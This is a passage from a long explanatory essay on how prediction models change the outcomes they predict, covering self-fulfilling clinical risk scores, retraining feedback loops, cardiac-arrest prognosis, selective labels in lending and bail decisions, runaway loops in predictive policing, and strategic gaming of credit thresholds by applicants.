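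- A model is harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one.
- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC in use is at least as high as its AUC on the old data.

This definition of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the everyday meaning because it concerns only the model's score, so a model can meet it and still do good.

The three assumptions are that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model arrived, that they treat only one of two groups once they have it, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

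The main theorem is that under these assumptions some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. Two further results identify them. The first, which is close to common sense, is that a model harms a group exactly when the new policy takes away a treatment that was helping the group or gives it one that hurts. The second is that, if no group's outcome is certain, the AUC cannot fall when the treatment does not lower the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, and must fall when the treatment lowers that chance in both.

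If an ordinary treatment helps everyone a little, a model that predicts survival is therefore guaranteed to be self-fulfilling. When doctors stop giving the treatment to everyone and withhold it from patients with a poor prognosis, those patients do worse and the model's AUC goes up, whatever the exact numbers are.

These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on old data, so a model with an excellent backtest is as capable of harming patients in this way as one with a poor backtest. This directly challenges the assumption that accuracy on past cases carries over to general use, and it would remain a problem even if the accuracy did carry over.

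Because the old policy was uniform and the new one is not, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if that change moves the two groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together. Whether moving apart is good news depends on which group moved, which gives eight cases:

| Predicted outcome and who now gets treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
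|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; patients with the best prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good outcome; patients with the best prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the top row and the heart-attack clinic in the bottom row. A rise in the AUC means harm in two rows and benefit in the other two, so nobody can interpret it without knowing what doctors did before.

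To see how large the effect might be, van Amsterdam and colleagues ran a numerical experiment with no patient data. They calculated outcomes for several thousand combinations of assumptions. The feature and the treatment could each change the odds of the outcome by a factor of up to 2.5, and the treatment could work equally well in both groups or better in one of them. Some quite ordinary combinations produced harmful self-fulfilling models, even when the treatment was beneficial on average and worked about equally well in both groups. In some of these harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the cancer example, which a developer would normally report as a clear improvement. Harmful cases therefore do not require extreme assumptions, but the experiment does not show how common they are in hospitals, because the researchers chose the values themselves.

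The assumptions are restrictive. Real risk scores combine dozens of variables, and doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a score is available. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They offer the table as a way to check afterwards whether a model caused harm, and they recommend randomised trials for new models. Still, their counterexample shows that a rising AUC can accompany extra deaths even with two groups and one treatment, so a hospital needs some further reason to trust a rising AUC from a model with that many variables.

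### Why good calibration can be a bad sign

In the two worked examples, checking calibration reveals what the AUC misses. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for the fast group, but only 20% survived. The heart-attack model predicted a rate of 40%, and the actual rate was 20%. In both cases, the gap between forecast and result equals the effect of the change in treatment, and its direction shows whether patients gained or lost.

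Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a striking consequence. Under their assumptions, if a model is calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated once doctors are acting on it, then it has made no difference to the outcome. The proof rests on one line. For each group,

new outcome rate − old outcome rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment

where treatment counts as 1 if the group gets it and 0 if not. For the fast-growing tumours, this is (0 − 1) × 0.2, or a fall of 20 percentage points. A model calibrated on the old data predicts the old rate. To be calibrated on the new data as well, it needs the new rate to equal the old one, so one of the two factors on the right must be zero. Either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment does nothing for them.

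Part of this also holds for more than two groups. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the average outcome. If the mix of patients is the same before and after the model is used, its average prediction is also the same, so if the model is calibrated both times, the average outcome has not changed. With many variables, some patients could still gain while others with the same score lost equally.

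Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. The cancer centre wanted to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy. If radiotherapy had not helped the fast group live longer, withdrawing it would have left survival unchanged and the model calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided a gruelling treatment that did not benefit them. Stable calibration means that using the model did not change the outcome it predicts, but using it may still have saved money or spared patients discomfort.

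The result is consistent with Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts are always possible, because those forecasts are calibrated on the data that arise while people are using them. They need not match records from before then.

Calibration is a less reliable warning in practice than in these examples. A calibration gap can also open because the patients have changed, or because the hospital introduced a better drug in the same year. Hospitals also commonly retrain the model when they see a gap, which closes it.

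### What retraining does to the record

The cancer centre retrains its model on the new records. The model now predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones, and both figures are correct. If the centre treats anyone with more than a 50% chance of survival, the decisions and outcomes stay the same. The model is performatively stable, with good calibration and a higher AUC than before. The records no longer contain any patients with fast-growing tumours who had radiotherapy.

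Retraining can undo the helpful model's benefit. Suppose the heart-attack clinic gives the drug to anyone with a risk above 25%. After a year of treatment, the retrained model puts the high-risk group at 20%, so nobody qualifies. The clinic stops the drug, the group's rate returns to 40%, the clinic resumes the drug after the next retraining, and the cycle repeats. A cut-off of 15% would have avoided this, but the clinic could not have known that from its original records.

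When few clinical AI systems were in use, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that such systems could make self-fulfilling predictions. A system might predict a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, leading doctors to offer palliative instead of curative treatment. The resulting deaths would then reinforce the prediction when the system learned from them.

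*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of this involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Because ECMO is expensive and risky, the hospital does not offer it to anyone whose chance is below 10%. From 2020 to 2025, such patients go without it and die. After retraining on records from those years, the model puts their chance at 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital has no evidence of this because none of them received it.

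The 10% rule also fails to separate how likely a patient is to die from how much treatment would help. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a patient can be very likely to die and still gain a great deal from treatment. A high risk of death may well mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure and no prospect of a transplant, but it may not mean that for the stem-cell patient. A model that predicts only the risk of death cannot distinguish between these cases.

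In their other hypothetical case, doctors act on a sepsis warning and prevent the drop in blood pressure it predicted. After enough of these apparent false alarms, staff may stop trusting the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice, because a model that scores badly may still be working if everyone follows it.

### Models that spoil one another's data

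A hospital rarely runs just one model. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when several models share the same records, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how closely doctors followed the models' warnings and how well the resulting treatment worked.

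For the first two tests below, Vaid and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that a model caught 90% of the patients who would die. They then measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. Lower specificity means more false alarms.

- When they retrained a mortality model once after use, it lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.
- When they built a new mortality model in a hospital that was already using a kidney-injury model, the new model lost 8% to 15%.
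- When they ran the two models side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The retrained model does worse because its new data include patients who looked gravely ill but survived because the old model had prompted treatment. It therefore underestimates how dangerous their symptoms are. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, where Vaid works, explains the second result similarly. Preventing one complication also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the data used to build the mortality model already distort the link between early symptoms and death. When two models run together, acting on one's prediction makes the other out of date.

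The second result is the biggest problem for a buyer, because a supplier could test a new mortality model thoroughly on a hospital's recent records without knowing that another company's product had affected them. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and suggest that hospitals may have to record which patients' care a model influenced.

The width of the ranges depends on what the researchers assumed about how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatments worked. Hospitals seldom know either in advance. The simulation also covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of admission data. It gives good reason to expect that models will interfere with each other, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much they will do so on a given ward.

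### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The best real-world evidence on self-fulfilling predictions in medicine comes from predictions made by human doctors. Many cardiac arrest patients remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted. Doctors check their reflexes, brain activity and blood for signs of severe brain damage, and if the outlook is very poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. Most deaths among these patients follow a decision to withdraw it.

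*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on the ethics of these predictions, describes a 62-year-old called Hans who dies in this way. The decision may have been reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because Hans would have died after the withdrawal either way. He then enters the research record as one more patient with those test results who did not recover. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* notes that this typically makes prognostic tests look more accurate than they are.

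Withdrawing life support causes the predicted death, but it is unclear how many of the patients would have recovered. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 international experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients from one American centre. The patients' potential for recovery was uncertain because 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support for neurological reasons and 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

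The study's headline figure is that in 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more. This sounds more alarming than it should, because all the experts on a case agreed on 1% or more in only 15.9% of cases. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and the whole panel did so in 18 cases, or about 1%. The typical estimate was below 1%. However, the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders. The study measures informed opinion about what would have happened, and the opinions varied a good deal.

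A more direct test is to follow patients whose life support continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest, excluding anyone whose doctors had withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. After a year, about a third of the patients had recovered enough to at least walk without help.

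Single tests in the first week were unreliable. Among the patients who later did well, 17.2% had lacked the pupil and corneal reflexes, and 10.5% had shown a highly abnormal pattern of brain activity. By two weeks, none of those who did well had two or more bad results. The numbers are small, so the true error rate for the combination of reflexes and brain activity could be as high as about 17%. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger groups of patients in South Korea and Italy, where life support was rarely or never withdrawn, and there too no pair of bad results gave a wrong prediction. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who had poor findings and stayed on life support.

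So there is little evidence that doctors routinely withdraw treatment from patients who would have recovered when they wait and combine several tests. But two bad results together identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who went on to do badly. Most of the rest have an indeterminate prognosis, and doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from them too. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the German patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. If self-fulfilling errors are common anywhere in this field, it is probably among patients in this group.

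Researchers could check the doctors' predictions only because some hospitals and countries kept treating patients whom others would have let die. If every hospital followed the same AI model with the same cut-off, researchers would lose this evidence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) adds that a model that learns from the results of its own decisions could make the problem worse than it is with doctors. It suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, which requires a record of which outcomes those are.

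### Prediction models in daily use

There is little direct evidence about AI models in daily use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved theorems, the ECMO and sepsis cases are hypothetical, Vaid and colleagues ran a simulation, and the cardiac-arrest studies concern human judgement. None of this work measures how many patients an AI model has harmed through self-fulfilling predictions in a real hospital. The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a hospital that monitored the AUC could record this harm as good performance. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that American and European medicines regulators have proposed focuses mostly on predictive performance.

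Self-defeating predictions are just as hard to identify. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong tested a widely used commercial sepsis prediction model on hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that a disappointing score in such a test may mean that the model predicts poorly in a new hospital or that doctors were preventing what it predicted, and that the score alone can't show which.

Scotland has run a model of this kind on almost its whole population for over a decade. Each month, the health service calculates a score, called SPARRA, for each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was built from the records of 4.8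 million people between 2013 and 2018. The third version was in use throughout those years.

On these records, the new version has an AUC of 0.799 and the old one 0.781. But if a doctor saw a high score from the old version and kept the patient out of hospital, that score counts as a mistake in the records. The new version, which no doctor had yet acted on, learned from the same records that such patients tend to stay out of hospital. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the old version. Relying on the new version could also lead doctors to drop the extra care that was keeping some patients well. The new version also uses more powerful methods, and the comparison doesn't show whether its higher AUC comes from those methods or from the way the records count prevented admissions.

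To check whether performance fades over time, Liley and colleagues also trained a model on data up to May 2014 and left it unchanged. It predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015, which is good evidence against a rapid drift in the population. It is only weak evidence about the influence of the scores, because doctors could see the old version's scores in each of those years, and an effect of constant size would not change the model's performance from year to year.

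## When decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

In the hospital cases, acting on a prediction changed what happened to the patient. A decision can also distort the data without changing anyone's behaviour or health, because it determines whose outcomes are recorded. A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants one. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked, and police discover few crimes on streets they don't patrol.

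Suppose 200 people with irregular incomes apply to a bank for loans. The loan officers interview them, lend to 50 who have steady seasonal contracts, and refuse the other 150. Five of the 50 default. Of the 150, 60 would have defaulted, but the bank has no record of this. The bank's files list each applicant's type of income but not what came up in the interview, so a model trained on the files assigns a 10% default risk to anyone with an irregular income. That figure is exactly right in a backtest on past loans. The bank then replaces the officers with the model and lends to all 200 applicants in a second, identical group. This time 65 default, or 32.5%, although the model has not changed any applicant's behavior.

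Researchers call this problem "selective labels", where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. In medicine, a version of it is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, a model's accuracy on those patients may not hold for the rest. Both mechanisms operate when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest.

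### Police patrols as draws from an urn

The gaps in the bank model's data came from the loan officers' decisions. A system that decides where to look next can also create new gaps. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple model of one police officer and two areas, A and B.

In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, an urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he finds a crime there, he adds a ball of the same colour. The balls are the crime record, and the share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The true crime rates never change. Ensign and colleagues call the allocation correct when each area's share of patrols equals its share of crime.

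Start with equal crime rates, so that a patrol finds a crime with the same probability λ in either area. If a share x of the balls is red, the red share of new balls is, on average,

λx / (λx + λ(1 − x)) = x

The urn tends to keep whatever share of red balls it already has, even if that is not the correct 50%. Lucky early finds can change the share considerably, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. A theorem about such urns shows that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, the final share averages 60% and falls within five percentage points of that about two thirds of the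 time.

Now let a patrol find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The correct share for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. The red share of new balls is now

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When half the balls in the urn are red, 47.6% of new balls are red. Once the urn's red share has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, so the share keeps falling. It can stop only at 0 or 1, and it moves away from 1 as soon as there are any black balls. In the long run, A gets no patrols even though it has almost half the crime.

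Reaching that long-run result can take an extremely long time. In this model the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11, so halving the ratio of red to black takes about 2,000 times as many black balls. Starting from 50 of each, A's share would fall to a third only after about 100,000 crimes had been recorded in B. The drift is much faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol, a commercial system that predicts crime from recent incidents. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing every day and used a bigger gap between the areas, patrols converged on one area within 1,000 simulated days.

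Residents also report crimes, and they do so wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that reports reflect the true rates and that reports and the officer's own finds each get half the weight. An average day then adds 0.05x + 0.05 to A's record and 0.055(1 − x) + 0.055 to B's. A's share settles where its part of the additions equals x:

(0.05x + 0.05) / (0.16 − 0.005x) = x

This simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0, so x = 11 − √111, or 46.4%. The general formula is

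x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where s is A's correct share and κ is the weighted total of reports from both areas divided by the weighted difference in what patrols find. Here κ is 0.105/0.005, or 21. Other values show how much depends on the reports:

| Crime rate in A and B | Weight on residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | none | 0% | 47.6% |
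| 10% and 11% | one tenth | 37.6% | 47.6% |
| 10% and 11% | half | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| 10% and 20% | half | 26.8% | 33.3% |

So even a modest weight on reports prevents the runaway result. When reports get half the weight and the areas have similar crime rates, the remaining error is trivial. The error grows as the crime rates differ more, and Ensign and colleagues note that this is when predicting crime is most useful.

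Victims' reports of crime are also incomplete. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using the rate at which victims in each district report it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) says that the models in the Bogotá simulation predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police.

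### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the officer's finds, each with a probability equal to the chance that he would patrol that area. Suppose he patrols A on 900 days out of 1,000 and B on the other 100. He finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so 89% of the recorded crime is in A. The correction discards 90% of the finds in A, leaving 9 on average, and 10% of those in B, leaving 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 equals the true ratio of 10 to 11. Dividing each count by the chance of a patrol gives the same ratio without discarding data (90/0.9 = 100 and 11/0.1 = 110), and survey statisticians have long used that method.

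The correction changes only the data that go into a system, so a police force could apply it to software it can't inspect. In simulations of PredPol with Oakland data, the uncorrected patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right value. But the police must know how likely each area was to get a patrol, and every area must have some chance of getting one, because no weighting can recover crimes from a street that officers never visit. The correction also can't help if officers find a larger share of the crimes in one area than in another.

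### Evidence from real cities

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Given the police records for 2011, the algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

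That result shows a model copying a skewed record. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed them back into the next day's forecast. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in those places. The 20% was an assumption, and no Oakland officer acted on these forecasts. HRDAG, a human-rights research group, replies to critics in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on its estimates of drug use, because even a representative record becomes unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols. This is right as long as patrols add to the record, and only field data can show how much they add.

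The best field data come from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, made by either an algorithm of the same kind or a human analyst. The choice between the two was random, and the officers didn't know which had made the map. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the two kinds of map. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

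This is reassuring about that system but is weak evidence about Oakland's. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from burglaries and car crimes, which the public mostly reports, and Brantingham and colleagues are pessimistic about systems that learn from arrests. Patrols guided by the algorithm also reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, so a patrolled street would generate fewer reports and drop down the list, the opposite of a runaway loop. And because the maps switched from day to day, the trial couldn't show what would happen if police followed only one of them for a year. A news report in the AI Incident Database also describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result. Independent checks are rare because the companies have not released their raw data (The Markup, 2021).

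It is therefore uncertain how common such loops are today. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that arrests are only one of several sources that current systems use.

Hotspot maps, the usual alternative to prediction software, may be no better. These maps mark where past crimes cluster. Semsar and colleagues compared them with PredPol by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore with real crime records, and both developed feedback loops. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of eight scenarios and was usually fairer between Black and white neighbourhoods, though Semsar and colleagues judged that its bias grew faster. In some scenarios the loop sent extra police to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city. On the first day PredPol was the most accurate in half the scenarios, but by the last day a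 hotspot map based on a year of records was the most accurate in six of the eight, so a police force that chose its system from the first day's results would often have chosen one that was less accurate by the end.

### The bail study

The strongest evidence for preferring an algorithm to human decision-makers comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which addressed the problem of selective labels. The study used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases came before a bail judge. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date, which makes some of its headline numbers sound more dramatic than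 they are.

The researchers trained a model on the released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record. It had an AUC of 0.707 on new cases, but they say this doesn't show whether the model would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already decide. Even a poor model would be better than releasing people at random, but an excellent one couldn't help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly. To compare the model with the judges, the researchers had to know what jailed defendants would have done if released.

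The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases were assigned mostly by who was on duty, so the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes were all on record, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. This step only removes people from a group with known outcomes, so nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done if released.

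The stricter judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number, starting with those the model rated riskiest, would have cut missed dates by 20.1%. Jailing only an extra 2.8% in that order could have matched the stricter judges' result. The comparison would be unfair if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that the files don't show. This seems unlikely, because a model trained only on the lenient judges' releases predicted the outcomes of the stricter judges' releases well.

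The best-known results come from a more ambitious simulation in which the model ranks everyone and also releases some people whom judges had jailed. It cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed about 42% fewer people with the same number of missed dates. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. That assumption fails if judges jail people for good reasons that the files omit, such as a gang tattoo. So they also tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The gains shrank but remained large, at about 14% fewer missed dates or 18% fewer people in jail.

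A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties, which counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, found gains of 18.8% and 24.5%. The New York study also casts doubt on judges' intuition. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' usual decisions, did better than the judges, because when they departed from those usual decisions they were on average responding to noise.

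Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis by Ashesh Rambachan that narrows the conclusion. He used the same New York data but assumed less about what judges are trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, and that an algorithm would improve on human decisions if it took over only where those errors occur. Whether it should take over every decision depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of releasing them. Prediction can't settle how to weigh those harms, which is a problem for the accuracy argument. The Dane County trial is a further warning that simulated gains from a custom-built model don't carry over to the risk scores courts use.

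The simulation also assumes that judges follow every recommendation, that police arrest the same people, and that released defendants miss court as often as they did under human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only pilot schemes could show the real effects, and that they aren't proposing to let algorithms decide. They also trained the model on the earlier years and tested it on early 2013, and the gains were at least as large. But human judges were still deciding in 2013, so the test could detect changes over time but not the effects of using the model.

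### What a single fixed rule would hide

The comparison of lenient and strict judges works only because judges disagree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same reliance on differences between human decision-makers. As with the cardiac arrest patients, this evidence would disappear if everyone followed one algorithm with one cut-off.

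*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two conditions under which researchers can fully make up for missing outcomes. First, among people with the same recorded facts, those with missing outcomes must be like those with known ones. Second, people with any given set of recorded facts must have some chance of getting the decision that reveals their outcome, which statisticians call overlap. Human judges often violate the first condition because they act on information that isn't recorded. A fully automated rule satisfies it because it uses only the recorded facts. But a fixed rule violates the second condition because it makes the same decision for everyone with the same recorded facts, so some groups never get the decision that reveals their outcome.

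After its losses, the bank from the start of this section retrains its model, which now gives people with irregular incomes a 32.5% risk of default. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so none of the 200 gets a loan, including the 50 with steady contracts, 45 of whom would have repaid. If the group's finances improve over the next decade, the bank won't notice. But if it lends to a group that is riskier than predicted, the defaults will appear in its books. A lender with a fixed rule can therefore see its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals, and post-deployment accuracy covers only the approvals.

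Human disagreement is still not a good way to gather evidence, because it can make a person's freedom depend on who was on duty. It leaves gaps, since no outcome is recorded for the kind of defendant whom even lenient judges always jail. People are also bad at making random choices. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to decide one way just because they decided that way in the previous case.

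### Making the machine explore

Software can provide the missing variation more reliably than people do, if its owner programs it to. The bank could have its model approve a random 10% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. About 20 of these loans a year would go to people with irregular incomes, and six or seven would default. Each result would represent ten applicants. After one year, the estimate of the group's risk would be accurate only to within about ten percentage points. After five years, the margin would be about five points, small enough for the bank to detect a large change in the group's risk. Because the software applies a set rate, the bank would know the exact probability of each decision. Ensign and colleagues' correction requires this probability, which no one knows for a human judge.

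Making some decisions at random is a good reply to the objection that automation destroys evidence, since only automation by a fixed rule does so. It is also practical, as the Los Angeles police showed when they chose their patrol maps at random on 510 test days across the three divisions. But an automated system won't explore in this way unless someone decides to accept the losses. Loans approved at random default more often than the others and make the system's results look worse, so a supplier that the bank judges on defaults has a reason to leave them out.

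Some decisions are too serious to make at random. Few courts would release a random sample of the defendants they consider most dangerous. For comatose patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* uses expert opinion instead. It scores a model in the normal way on patients whose outcome is certain and uses doctors' estimates, like those that Elmer and colleagues collected, for the rest.

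Exploration also can't supply facts that nobody recorded. The random loans would show the bank that about a third of people with irregular incomes default, but not that those with seasonal contracts default 10% of the time and the others 40%. To discover that, someone would have to ask applicants about their contracts and write down the answers.

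## How the people judged, and the people who used to judge, adapt

Suppose the bank does start asking applicants about their contracts, and applicants learn that a seasonal contract helps. Some look for steadier work, while others ask a cousin with a farm to sign a false contract. The answers are then less reliable evidence than they were when the loan officers first asked the question. Loan officers who stop interviewing applicants will probably also get worse at it.

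### When a better score is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard model of how applicants react. The institution first publishes a rule. Each person sees it and may change the facts it uses, which takes money or effort depending on the size of the change. They do so only if a favourable decision is worth more to them than that money or effort. The institution wants its decisions to be right about what people were like before they reacted.

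Suppose 100 loan applicants have credit scores from 1 to 100, one at each score. Those who start with 50 or more will repay, and the rest will default. A loan is worth $105 to each applicant and raising the score by one point costs $10, so anyone will buy up to ten points to get a loan, but no more.

| Published threshold | Correct decisions on old records | Correct decisions in use | Who pays to raise their score |
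|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 90% | Ten applicants who will default |
| 60 | 90% | 100% | Ten applicants who will repay |

With a threshold of 50, applicants who start between 40 and 49 buy enough points to qualify and then default. A threshold of 60 keeps them out, because even someone at 49 would need eleven points. But the ten applicants between 50 and 59, who would repay anyway, must now spend a total of $550 to get their loans. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes the same point, that plainly qualified people have to make an extra effort because others might cheat. A bank that chose its threshold from old records would pick 50, which does worse than 60 once applicants respond to it.

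Retraining only partly solves the problem. Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 50, learns how every applicant turns out, and changes the threshold whenever a different one would have produced fewer mistakes on the latest data. In the first year, 11 people score exactly 50 and ten of them default, so the bank raises the threshold to 51. The next year, nine defaulters pay to raise their scores to 51, and the bank raises the threshold again. When it reaches 55, five of the people with exactly that score default and six repay. Rejecting them all would prevent five mistakes but cause six, so the bank stops. The threshold is now performatively stable and 95% of the bank's decisions are correct, but with a threshold of 60 they all would be.

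### Gaming and improvement

The example assumes that buying points does not improve an applicant's ability to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a reaction "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and "improvement" if it makes the outcome better. Hardt and colleagues give an example of gaming in school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose pupils, and parents might respond by filling the attic with unread books. If parents read the books with their children, that would be improvement.

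If the ten applicants between 40 and 49 raised their scores by paying off debts, and could then repay a loan, the threshold of 50 would be right every time and the bank would make ten more good loans. Raising the threshold to 60 would then shut out people the rule had helped. The bank can't tell from its old records which kind of reaction to expect, because they show that high scores and repayment went together, but not whether raising a person's score makes that person more likely to repay.

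Patients can also game a score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra care after leaving hospital and exaggerates symptoms to qualify.

### Why the perfectly rational applicant is a poor guide

The applicants in the example know the rule exactly and never waste money. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, found three problems with assuming this.

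First, it predicts that everyone who reacts will land exactly on the threshold, leaving a gap just below it, and this pattern rarely appears in real data. In American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates, the distribution was smooth at 620. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though restaurants can post fake reviews. New York's high-school exams did show a jump at the pass mark, but teachers had caused it by raising the marks of pupils who had just failed. The jump disappeared after the state changed how teachers graded the exams, although pupils still had good reason to want to pass. The credit evidence is the weakest of the three, since lenders use different cut-offs and look at more than the score.

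The second problem is that no rule is stable if some people don't react. In the loan example, one such person is enough. Suppose the applicant at 53 never buys points. With the threshold at 55, the bank turns him away, sees that he would have repaid, and notices that nobody else has a score between 45 and 54. So it lowers the threshold to 53, and the defaulters' scores follow it down. No threshold is stable any more, and the bank has to keep retraining forever.

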